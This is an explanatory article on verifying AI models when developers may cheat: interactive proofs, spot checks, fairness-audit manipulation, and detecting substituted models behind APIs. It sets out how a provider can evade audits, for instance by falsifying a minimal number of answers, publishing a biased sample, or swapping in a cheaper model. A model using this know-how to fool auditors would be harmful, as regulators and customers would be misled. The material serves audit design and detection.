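# Auditing AI Models When the Party Being Checked May Cheat

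## What verification means when one side may lie

In an audit of an AI model, someone other than its developer checks a claim about how the model behaves or how the developer made it. A regulator may want an audit before a model decides on loans or medical treatment, a customer before buying a model, and a government before trusting a rival state to keep an agreement on AI. In most of these cases the evidence comes from the developer, who knows the model best and has the most to lose from a bad result. Unlike ordinary software testers, auditors therefore have to allow for the possibility that someone fabricated the evidence.

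Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or refuse loan applications. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that the lender has set by training. In training, a computer runs the model on past loans and adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the record. A regulator tells the lender to show that the model is accurate and fair, which makes the lender the prover and the regulator the verifier. The lender's claim has to be precise enough to be false, for instance that the model misjudges at most 5% of applicants and that its approval rates for men and women differ by at most five percentage points. The evidence could be the model's decisions on applications that the regulator wrote, a copy of the weights, the records of the training run, a mathematical proof, or a statement signed by a chip.

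### Completeness and soundness

The regulator's procedure can wrongly fail an honest lender or pass a dishonest one. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) founded the theory of interactive proofs, which provides the standard terms for avoiding these errors. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim passes with high probability. Soundness means that a false claim fails with high probability, whatever the prover does. The exact probabilities matter little, because a verifier can make both errors as unlikely as it likes by repeating the procedure and taking the majority result. *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (Vadhan, 2007) therefore requires only that true claims pass at least two thirds of the time and false ones at most one third.

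The most important part of the definition is that soundness must hold "whatever the prover does", even if the prover uses a strategy nobody has thought of yet. Completeness concerns only the honest prover. Under the definition of Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier need not know or trust anything about the prover, but it must trust that its own coin tosses are random.

Vadhan gives an example of how this is possible. A prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, scrambles its labels, shows the prover the result and asks which network it came from. If the networks differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the scrambled copy gives no information about the coin toss, so the prover can only guess.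 If the verifier repeats the test twenty times, a lying prover has about a one in a million chance of guessing right every time.

The lender's audit has no such protection. Suppose the regulator sends 1,000 applications, half from men and half from women, and the model approves about 60% of them. If the true gap between the groups' approval rates is two points, an honest lender will still fail about 18% of audits because chance pushes the measured gap past five points. With 10,000 applications, that falls to about 0.1%. The larger sample also helps catch a lender that is wrong in good faith. A model with a true gap of ten points passes about 5% of the time with 1,000 applications and almost never with 10,000.

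Suppose the lender keeps one model for its customers and another for the regulator. It knows which questions the regulator asks and which figure the regulator will compute, so it can choose answers that meet the threshold, however large the sample. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) shows that, in general, a verifier that sees only one audit interface cannot detect any manipulation that satisfies the fairness threshold. A compliant company answers truthfully, a non-compliant one answers from a substitute that complies, and both pass, so the verifier learns nothing about the model behind the interface.

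A low error rate on honest provers, even a carefully measured one, is not evidence of soundness. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2024) require a low rate of false acceptances and separately require that the rate stay low when the prover misbehaves.

### Four kinds of prover

How much soundness a verifier needs depends on the kind of prover it faces. The mildest case is a prover that is honest but mistaken, such as a lender whose staff tested the wrong version of the model. Carefully repeating the lender's tests will usually reveal the mistake. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort audits of leading AI companies into four levels of assurance. They expect the two lower levels to catch errors but to be less likely to catch fraud. The highest level aims to withstand active deception,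 but they judged it infeasible at the time of writing.

A semi-honest party follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives. A semi-honest lender would answer from its real model and study the regulator's questions for hints about the next audit. Since a semi-honest party supplies no false evidence, the label matters more for the verifier than for the party being checked. Duddu and colleagues treat a prospective buyer of a model as semi-honest, with no reason to cheat and some reason to be curious about the training data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption about its auditor, but an auditor can also cheat. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a company that works through a colluding auditor, one of several who pool their results.

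A covert prover is willing to cheat, but only if it expects to get away with it. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, introduced this model for businesses and governments that would lie for advantage but cannot risk being caught. The paper defines the deterrence factor as the probability that an attempt to cheat is detected. In its basic protocol, one party prepares two encrypted copies of a computation and the other opens one at random to check it, so the checker detects a single bad copy half the time. With ten copies and nine opened, the probability is nine tenths. The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because an attempt that escapes detection still succeeds.

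A malicious prover may do anything it can compute, and the risk of being caught does not deter it. Most practical cryptography assumes that its computing power is limited, but theorists sometimes drop that assumption. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) defines soundness for machine learning against a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier relies on its own random choices and on a data sample that it draws itself. Protecting against worse behaviour takes more work. Aumann and Lindell reported that protocols secure against semi-honest parties were efficient, that very few protocols secure against malicious parties were efficient enough to use, and that the simplest version of their covert protocol took about twice the work of the semi-honest one.

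### Cooperation is not honesty

Many methods for checking AI models need the prover's help. The prover has to hand over weights, run a program or let inspectors into a building. An audit that depends on such help is a cooperative audit, a term that describes access and incentives rather than honesty. Duddu and colleagues assume that the prover will give the verifier full access to its model because it wants to pass, and in the same design they assume that the prover may be malicious. These assumptions are compatible because a lender that wants a licence, for example, has a reason both to give access and to cheat.

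*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing from certification. In auditing, the provider trusts the verifier with the training data. The verifier may be an internal team looking for the company's own mistakes, or an outsider checking a provider that may or may not have trained the model honestly. In certification, neither side trusts the other. The verifier never sees the training data, and the provider need not have followed any prescribed procedure. Tan and colleagues still assume that the dataset is authentic, so their threat model excludes a provider that forges it. Other writers use the terms more loosely. For example, the "auditor" of Luck and colleagues sees no training data and would be a certifier under these definitions.

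### What the verifier gets to see

Access comes in rough steps, and each leaves something in the prover's hands.

| Access | What the verifier can do | What the prover still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send inputs and read outputs | Which model answers |
| Weights | Read the model and run it on its own machines | Whether customers get the same model, and how it came about |
| Training data and records | Trace the training run or repeat parts of it | Whether the records are genuine and leave nothing out |
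| Premises and staff | Inspect machines, read internal messages, question employees | What happens at sites and on machines that nobody has declared |

The established name for the first step is black-box access. The second is usually called white-box access, but definitions of it are inconsistent. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) includes the weights, the model's internal calculations and the ability to train it further, and uses a separate term, "outside-the-box" access, for information about development. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds the training procedure and the source code but typically not the training data. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021) includes the input data, and the glossary of Brundage and colleagues also includes the training data. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable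 Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, found the terms so inconsistent in work on privacy that they stopped using them and instead state whether the auditor sees the model at every stage of training or only at the end. The narrow sense is more useful for comparing audits. In that sense, white-box access means that the verifier can read the weights and run the model itself, and access to the training data is granted separately.

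More access does not make evidence more trustworthy. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence by the strongest adversary it can withstand. An AI system's own account of what it did gets the lowest grade, 0. Logs that the provider controls get 1, since the provider can alter them but the system cannot. Records that nobody can change after a fixed moment get 2, and records that nobody could have fabricated before that moment get 3. A regulator who receives the complete weights and training logs straight from the provider's servers, with nothing to authenticate them, still has only grade 1 evidence.

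### Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and protected hardware

Cryptographers and chip makers offer three tools for raising that grade. The simplest is the commitment, a short value that the lender computes from its model and publishes. Vadhan compares it to a locked box. The value is hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the model, and binding, meaning the lender cannot later open it to show a different model. If the regulator has a commitment to the model it tested, and someone checks later decisions against that commitment, the lender cannot swap in another model undetected. But a commitment preserves whatever went into it, including false or partial records. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a survey of public web addresses in which 74 readings stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of the reading program. A commitment to such a reading would be valid but would cover only the beginning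 of the page.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. In the version Vadhan describes, the prover claims to have coloured the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. The prover shuffles the three colours, locks each point's colour in a box and hands over all the boxes. The verifier picks one link at random and receives the keys to the boxes at its two ends. It sees two different colours but, because of the shuffling, learns nothing about the rest. If no valid colouring exists, at least one link has matching ends, and the verifier will very probably pick such a link over enough rounds, each with a fresh shuffle. Real protocols use commitments in place of boxes, and the method extends to any statement that a computer could check quickly if it saw the hidden data. The lender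 could use this method to prove that its committed model errs on fewer than 5% of a given set of applications. The proof covers only that set, and a lender that knows the set in advance can craft its training data to suit it, as Luck and colleagues showed. Computing time is the other limit. Tan and colleagues estimate that a step-by-step proof of the training of VGG-11, a small image classifier, would take 118,671 hours.

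A trusted execution environment (TEE) relies on hardware instead of mathematics. It is a protected area of a chip, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. The chip can issue an attestation, a statement of what software and data it ran, signed with a key stored in the hardware. A lender could run the regulator's test inside a TEE and send back the score with the signature. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) points out that the regulator then has to trust the manufacturer. The regulator also relies on the key staying secret, which is harder to ensure when the lender owns the machine and keeps it in its own building.

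### The arithmetic of spot checks

Verifiers can rarely check everything, so they check a random sample. Suppose a fraction f of the evidence items are false and the verifier examines k items at random. Each item examined is true with probability 1 − f, and all k are true with probability (1 − f)^k. The verifier therefore finds at least one false item with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Share of false items | 50 checks | 500 checks | 3,000 checks |
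|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 95% |

For a 95% chance of detection, the verifier needs roughly 3/f checks. This number barely depends on the total amount of evidence unless the sample is a large share of it, in which case the chance of detection is somewhat higher than the formula gives. The same rule applies to the colouring proof, where one bad link among 1,000 corresponds to the bottom row of the table.

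The formula holds only if the prover has fixed every item before it learns which ones the verifier will draw. Audits use commitments mainly to ensure this. The formula also requires the verifier to recognise every false item it checks. If 5% of items are false and a check of a false item detects it only half the time, 50 checks will catch at least one 72% of the time instead of 92%.

The prover also chooses f. A covert prover will weigh the gain from cheating against the penalty and the chance of being caught. If that chance is 92%, a penalty of about a twelfth of the gain is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. If it is 5%, the penalty has to be about twenty times the gain. How much a prover can achieve by falsifying 0.1% of the items depends on what they are. Misreporting one loan in a thousand is worth little to a lender, but a single false step in the record of a training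 run may be all a prover needs.

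## Fairness audits in which the company sees the questions

In 2024, regulators in Japan were worried about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both, runs a public database called the Ad Library, where anyone can search its ads by keyword. The company realised that the regulators were using these searches as a "simple test" of how well it dealt with scams, and it feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Meta staff therefore identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported this on 31 December 2025 from internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the article with a later correction.

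The staff found fewer than 100 such ads in the last week of the effort, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator, Fumiaki Kobayashi, said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta had estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue. It then built keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". Smalley (2026), in *European Commission*, reports a preliminary finding of 3 December 2026 that Meta broke EU law by failing to protect users from scam ads. The finding concerns how Meta assessed and reduced the risk, and the company can still contest it.

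Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the deletions were not misleading, because the ads disappeared from the platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point about the deleted ads, but the regulators wanted to measure fraud across the whole platform, and they could no longer do that with searches whose results Meta had already cleaned. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* uses the case as its main example and describes the keywords as the regulators' own. According to Reuters, they came from Japanese users in general, so Meta had to guess what the regulators would search for. A company that answers an auditor's questions about an AI model does not have to guess, because it receives the questions.

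### How few answers a company has to change

Most research on this problem measures fairness by the demographic parity gap, the difference between the rates at which two groups receive a favourable decision. If a lender approves 62% of men and 52% of women, its gap is ten percentage points. The auditor picks a set of applications (the audit set), collects the lender's decisions on them, computes the gap d and passes the lender if d is between −ε and ε, where ε is a chosen threshold.

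The measure is easy to compute because it requires no information about who would have repaid a loan. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that this also makes it the easiest fairness measure to manipulate, since the lender can change any decision without having to match a known outcome. They add that regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance, which gives the company time to prepare.

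The minimum number of false answers follows from simple arithmetic. Say the audit set holds n₁ men and n₀ women, and the lender favours men. If the lender turns one man's approval into a refusal, the men's approval rate falls by 1/n₁. If it turns one woman's refusal into an approval, the women's rate rises by 1/n₀. Either way the gap shrinks by at most 1/n_min, where n_min is the size of the smaller group. To bring the gap from d down to ε, the lender has to flip at least

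(d − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up to a whole number. With 400 questions split evenly between the groups, hiding a gap of 0.01 above the threshold takes 0.01 × 200 = 2 flips. If only 40 of the 400 applications come from the smaller group, one flip is enough.

A longer questionnaire does not help much. To meet a five-point threshold, a lender with a ten-point gap has to flip 25 answers in a balanced audit of 1,000 applications and 250 in an audit of 10,000. Either way, it falsifies 2.5% of its answers, and the chance that a spot check catches it depends on that share.

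### Questions with known answers

An auditor can catch a changed answer if it already knows the true one. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* calls such questions canaries. The auditor might get the true answers by using the company's public service as an ordinary customer, or by paying people to label the cases, and then mix these questions in with the rest. If the company flips m of n answers and the auditor has planted k canaries, the chance that at least one canary comes back changed is

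1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

This is the spot-check formula with an added factor q, the probability that the company cannot tell a canary from the other questions. The table gives the results for a balanced audit of 400 questions in which the company never recognises a canary (q = 1).

| Gap hidden | Answers flipped | Caught with 10 canaries | Caught with 50 canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 5% | 22% |
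| 0.05 | 10 | 22% | 72% |
| 0.20 | 40 | 65% | 99.5% |

Canaries therefore work well against a company with a lot to hide and badly against one that is slightly over the limit.

The formula also assumes that the auditor knows what the company's model actually outputs. Human labels only give the correct answers, and even an honest company's model is sometimes wrong. One model in the paper's experiments predicts credit-card defaults with 82% accuracy, so an honest company's answers would differ from the labels on about nine of 50 correctly labelled canaries. An auditor that relies on labels therefore has to allow some disagreement, and a company can cheat undetected if it stays within that allowance.

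Garcia Bourrée and colleagues worked out how much a company can hide in such an audit. In their analysis, the auditor starts with a prior, which is the set of models it could reasonably expect from an honest company. The audit tests whether the company's answers are fair and whether a model in that set could have given them. A company that knows the prior can always pass both tests by choosing fair answers that one of those models could give. Such answers must exist, because otherwise the auditor could call the company unfair without asking it anything. If the auditor's prior comes from a public benchmark dataset, a company that has read the dataset can therefore cheat in this way.

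A private set of labelled examples gives the auditor a better chance of catching a company that cheats. The auditor counts how often the company's answers disagree with the labels and flags the company if the count is too high. The company cannot see the labels, so its best strategy is to reach parity with as few changes to its real answers as possible. The chance of catching it depends on how large the gap between groups is in the labels, relative to the disagreement the auditor tolerates. If the labels show no gap, the auditor has no chance of catching the company, because in this model the smallest correction towards parity never takes the company's answers further from the labels.

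They tested this on Minnesota census data, with models that predicted whether a person had a job, and on photographs of celebrities, with models that predicted attributes such as smiling. To play the cheating company, they used four standard methods for repairing unfair models to doctor the audit answers. The company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, in most cases the model's whole gap. They then let the auditor flag any company that made more errors than the best model they could train, and raised the number of questions from 100 to 5,000. For smile recognition, the gap the company could hide shrank towards zero. In the other three settings, the company could still hide some of the gap however many questions the auditor asked.

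Honest models make few errors when recognising smiles, so the auditor can be strict. Loan defaults are harder to predict, so a company has more room to hide false answers among honest mistakes. A strict threshold based on the best available model could also flag an honest company whose model is merely worse. The theory leaves out this risk because it assumes that an honest company always falls within the auditor's expectations.

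### Hiding the questions

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* proposes R²esPIR, a protocol that prevents the company from learning which of its answers the auditor reads. The auditor and the company first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The company runs its model on all of them, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a commitment to the table, which prevents the company from changing the answers later. The auditor then draws its audit set at random from the candidates, reads only those answers and computes the gap as usual.

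The reading step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in someone else's database without revealing which one. The answers can be pictured as a grid. To read the seventh column, the auditor writes a list of numbers with a 1 in seventh place and 0 everywhere else, encrypts each number separately and sends the list to the company. The company multiplies its grid by the list, which the encryption scheme lets it do without being able to read the numbers, and returns the result. The zeros remove every column except the seventh, but the company does the same arithmetic on all of them and cannot tell which one remains. The auditor then decrypts the result to get its answer.

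A company that cannot see the audit set has to make its answers look fair across all the candidates, with some margin in case the draw goes against it. The paper's main theorem gives a number of flips that is enough to pass with probability 1 − δ:

(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min.

Here d is the gap on the whole candidate set, and N_min is the size of the smaller group in it. The company has a larger group to work on than in the earlier bound, and the square root gives it an extra margin.

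If the candidate set is five times the size of the audit set, the company has to falsify five times as many answers, but they make up the same share of the total, so a canary is no more likely to be among them. The share rises only if the company leaves a margin below the threshold to allow for chance. Suppose the lender with a ten-point gap and a five-point threshold faces an auditor who reads 1,000 answers, half for each group, from a much larger table. If the lender could see the questions, it would falsify 2.5% of its answers, and an auditor using 50 perfect canaries would catch it 72% of the time. If it cannot see them and cuts its gap to exactly five points, it fails the fairness test about half the time by chance. To pass that test 82% of the time, it has to cut the gap to two points. It then falsifies 4% of its answers, and the auditor catches it 87% of the time with the same canaries.

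That improvement is real but smaller than the theorem suggests. The theorem gives a sufficient number of flips, but nobody has proved that fewer would fail. In the lender's case, the theorem's margin is 11 points, more than twice the threshold, although three points was enough.

The experiments used records of credit-card defaults, the COMPAS data on reoffending by criminal defendants, and a collection of social media posts called HateDay. In each setting the company wanted to hide half of its model's gap, the candidate set was twice as large as the audit set, and the auditor had up to 50 canaries. Three of the seven settings show the range:

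| Data and groups | Share of smaller group | Flips if questions are visible | Flips if hidden | Caught if visible (50 canaries) | Caught if hidden (50 canaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 34% | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit cards, gender | 40% | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| HateDay, language | 8% | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The detection rates were calculated by putting the numbers of flips into the canary formula, not measured in attacks on a working system. The rough doubling in the last two columns also depends on how the experiments chose the threshold. In all seven settings the theorem's margin was larger than the threshold, so the formula gave a target gap below zero. Since that is impossible, the calculation had the company remove its entire gap. The threshold was half the gap, so removing all of it took twice the share of false answers needed to reduce it to the threshold.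 With a threshold at a tenth of the gap, the same calculation would have raised the share by only about 11%.

The cryptography takes little computation. After a one-time preparation phase, a lookup in a 128-kibibyte table, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, takes about a millisecond and eight kibibytes of traffic. A lookup in an eight-gibibyte table takes 3.6 seconds. The company also has to run its model on every candidate, which for a large model could take far more computation than the lookups.

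R²esPIR needs a regulator with the power to impose it and a candidate set that resembles the company's real customers. The company can also still cheat in one way, because it knows every case in the candidate set and can doctor the whole table before committing to it. Only the canaries connect the table to the decisions customers receive. In a stronger design, the company would run its model on encrypted questions, so it would never see them and nobody would have to agree on candidates. This approach often requires changes to the model, and the paper judges it too slow for now.

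### True answers, false conclusions

A company can also mislead an auditor without falsifying any answers, by choosing which true ones to publish. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara showed in 2020 that a company allowed to publish a labelled dataset as proof of its fairness can fool auditors with a biased sample. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues count this among the basic attacks on audits. The lender that approves 62% of men and 52% of women could publish 500 genuine records for each group, with 285 approvals in each, and the published gap would be zero. If the lender also matched the ages and incomes in the sample to those of its real customers, a comparison with the population would show nothing odd. Canaries would not detect this, because no answer has changed. The defence is for the auditor to draw the sample and, given the risk of crafted training data, to keep the sample secret until the company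 has trained its model.

Auditors can instead disguise their questions as ordinary traffic. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* considers hospitals, employers and civil-society organisations that each put their own cases to a language model and share only the totals for how many cases they submitted from each group and how many received a favourable decision. The design assumes the company cannot distinguish these questions from its customers' and so answers them truthfully. However, a company can recruit an auditor to report invented totals. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors, a model that judged whether online comments were toxic had a true gap of 23 points between comments about Christians and comments about Muslims. Two dishonest auditors were enough to bring the measured gap within the limit.

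The proposed defence, Auditopus, splits the audit into rounds with a fixed number of questions. Honest auditors keep drawing from the same pool of cases, so their totals stay steady. A dishonest auditor has to keep adjusting its totals to cancel out everyone else's, and the others give less weight to any auditor whose reports are inconsistent over time. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no moderately or very unfair model passed, although models just over the limit remained hard to catch. The threat model assumes that the dishonest auditors do not coordinate, which is generous because they all work for the same company.

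The company can also answer every question truthfully and replace its model once the audit is over. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, requiring only that the new model give the same answers to the audit questions, in case the auditor asks them again. Earlier work by Yan and Zhang had suggested that an auditor who knew what type of model the company used could choose questions that limit such changes. This can work for simple models, where one answer restricts what the others can be. But if a model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, its decision on one applicant reveals nothing about its decision on the next. Godinot and colleagues proved that in this case no method of choosing questions, even one that adapts to each answer, does better than random sampling. Their experiments on models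 of increasing flexibility agreed with the theory, and they conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much the company can widen the gap after an audit. It can do so by refusing members of the disadvantaged group whom it used to approve and approving members of the favoured group whom it used to refuse. If there are N such people, the auditor checks B of them and the larger group has s members, the company can widen the gap by at least (N − B)/s. When the groups are the same size and the auditor chooses the best possible questions, this is also the most the company can widen it.

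A hypothetical lender has 5,000 male and 5,000 female applicants and approves 62% of the men and 58% of the women. It could widen this gap by approving any of the 1,900 men it refused or refusing any of the 2,900 women it approved, 4,800 people in all. Even if an audit of 1,000 applicants covers only people in this group, the lender can still change the other 3,800 decisions, which would widen the gap by 76 points, from four to 80. To rule out any increase, the auditor would have to check all 4,800, almost half of the applicants. It would also have to know who they were before it asked, and an auditor with only black-box access does not know this.

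No lender that wants to make money would go that far. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to ordinary models trained on real data, the gap grew by less than the formula allows. Larger audits reduced the growth further but did not eliminate it. In practice, models do change around audits, whatever the reason. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite a study of political polarisation on Facebook that was criticised because the platform's recommendation algorithm behaved differently during the study than before it. An auditor can guard against a switch after the audit by asking new questions later, or by checking that the model serving customers is the one it tested.

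## Checking which language model an API serves

An auditor who has tested a language model still has to find out whether customers get the same one. Most customers reach such a model through an API, an online interface that accepts text and returns the model's reply. They pay for a named model, but the reply does not show which model produced it. A provider can save money by answering some or all requests with a smaller model or a quantized copy of the named one. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory and costs less to run.

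Accidents can also degrade a service. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at the AI company Anthropic that kept its service from choosing the most likely words and went undetected for weeks. Some replies to English requests contained Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites an evaluation of companies that serve Kimi K2, a model whose weights anyone can download. Some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to the reference version in how they used outside tools.

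### Tests that see only text

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers four ways a provider can cheat and examines how well the available tests work against them. The provider can quantize the model, send a random share of requests to a substitute, recognise test questions and use the real model only for those, or withhold information that would help customers check.

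Asking the model what it is reveals little. The models tested gave the name of their family and developer, but answered questions about their size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also use a system prompt (a hidden instruction placed before the customer's text) to tell the model to claim another identity.

Classifiers that learn to recognise a model's writing style are better at detecting a substitute when it is a different model than when it is an 8-bit copy of the original. In earlier work, they identified unrelated models with about 98% accuracy and distinguished larger from smaller models in the same family with about 80% accuracy. Cai and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier to distinguish models from their own 8-bit copies, and accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance.

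Test scores hardly distinguish the copies from the original either. Meta's Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the copy did better, scoring 33.2% against 29.6%. A provider that recognises the test questions can send them to the real model, much as Meta cleaned up the searches it expected regulators to run. It can also keep its temperature secret, which is the setting that controls how random the choice of words is, and blame a poor score on a high temperature.

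A statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy compares whole collections of replies. The customer sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then counts the positions at which two replies contain the same token (a word or part of a word). The test computes

average matches within the API's replies + average matches within the trusted replies − 2 × average matches between the two groups.

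The result is close to zero if one model wrote both groups, and larger if the replies within each group resemble each other more than they resemble those in the other group. For small models, the test caught 8-bit copies less than 20% of the time. It worked better on models with 70 billion weights, but when the provider used the copy for only 20% of requests, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate.

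Some APIs report the probability that the model gave to each token it chose. Cai and colleagues found these probabilities the strongest evidence available without special hardware, because even quantization changes them. However, the customer needs the model's weights to calculate the expected probabilities, and the provider has to report the actual ones. Four of the 11 services the researchers surveyed in March 2025 reported none. The researchers concluded that no software test was reliable against a determined provider, and saw more promise in trusted execution environments.

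### Telling substitution from honest variation

Honest providers may run the same model at different temperatures, exclude unlikely words, penalise repetition or add system prompts, usually without documenting these choices. A test that compares an API with one reference copy may mistake such settings for the substitution of another model, while a more tolerant test may miss real substitution. *API-TAIL* (Mei et al., 2026) tries to distinguish the two by examining a batch of replies, because an honest setting shifts all the replies together, while substituting a model for some requests changes only the replies to those requests.

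The auditor needs the claimed model's weights but only text from the API. It runs the claimed model over each reply and computes every token's surprisal s, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The model's probabilities also determine the surprisal to expect at that point, H, and its variance, σ². The score for the whole reply is

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²),

where both sums run over the tokens. If the claimed model wrote the reply at the assumed temperature, z should rarely exceed 3. The auditor tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of all the z scores closest to zero. This removes most of the shared shift. It then counts the replies whose score is still above 3.

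To decide what count is too high, the auditor itself runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 settings it considers legitimate. For each setting, it finds the count that 95% of honest audits do not exceed, and uses the highest of these counts as its threshold.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 ordinary services that offered one of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. For each service, at most 6.9% of simulated audits gave a false alarm. To measure detection, they mixed real replies from cheaper models with replies they had generated from the claimed one. The table shows how often an audit of 200 requests caught each substitute for Qwen3.8-27B, with the services' default settings and replies of up to 400 tokens.

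| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

If 10% of replies come from the substitute, an audit of 200 replies will include about 20 of them, and six unusual replies are enough to trigger an alarm. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges. In tests with short replies, maximum mean discrepancy never detected the main substitutes at the 10% rate when it used the same number of API requests and had to tolerate the same honest settings.

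The last two rows of the table involve the same model on two platforms. At the 10% rate, doubling the number of requests to 400 raised detection to 93% for the outside provider's version but left it at zero for the developer's version. The simulated provider did not try to evade the test. If a change of platform can hide a substitute, a provider free to choose its settings could look for ones with the same effect.

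The result also depends on which settings the auditor accepts as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the permitted settings, the Qwen developer's own service triggered false alarms in 27% of short-reply audits. Their list also permits 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so the audit is not meant to detect quantization. Three Qwen services that openly used 4-bit weights almost never triggered an alarm.

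A reseller can also switch models partway through a conversation. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, studied a reseller that sends the first four turns to the model the customer pays for and the rest to a cheaper one. Customers resend the whole conversation with every turn, so later turns cost more, and switching halfway through eight turns cuts the bill by 52–61%. The cheaper model picks up the style of the earlier replies, which makes the switch harder to detect. A classifier's detection rate fell from 97% to 72% when DeepSeek took over from Claude Sonnet, and from 87% to 54% when Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company, took over.

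Auditors can instead ask for something like a random number, because each model gives some answers more often than others. That exposed the substitutes, but a long conversation also changes which answers a genuine model tends to give. An auditor who had learned Sonnet's usual answers from fresh conversations would wrongly flag it in 28% of long ones. Tian therefore sends the same conversation to the official model several times and checks whether the reseller's reply stands out from the official ones. After four turns and 16 calls to the official model, this caught 81% of substitutions with a false alarm rate of 5.6%. The method works even when the weights are secret, but it can't detect a developer downgrading its own service, because it uses the official service as the standard.

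### Recomputing the reply

A verifier that has the weights can also repeat the provider's calculation, but it may get a different reply even if the provider is honest. Computers round their results, and the order of operations affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds back to 100 after each addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. In a language model, the order depends on the chip, the software and how many other customers' requests the machine is processing. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times through the same model and software, produced 80 different replies, although the model always chose the token it scored highest. These rounding differences also make it harder to check a training run by repeating it.

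In ordinary use, a model gives every possible token a score, and the software usually adds randomness deliberately. It adds a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A starting number called a seed determines all the random numbers. In Token-DiFR, the method Karvonen and colleagues propose, the provider and the verifier use the same seed. If the provider is honest, their calculations differ only through rounding, and more than 98% of the tokens match.

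For each mismatch, the verifier calculates the gap between its highest total and its total for the provider's token. If "dog" came to 7.30 and "cat" to 7.31, rounding could easily explain why the provider returned "dog". A gap of 3 would be much harder to explain. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest machines. Because it can process a finished reply all at once, it typically handles three to five times as many tokens per second as it would when writing one.

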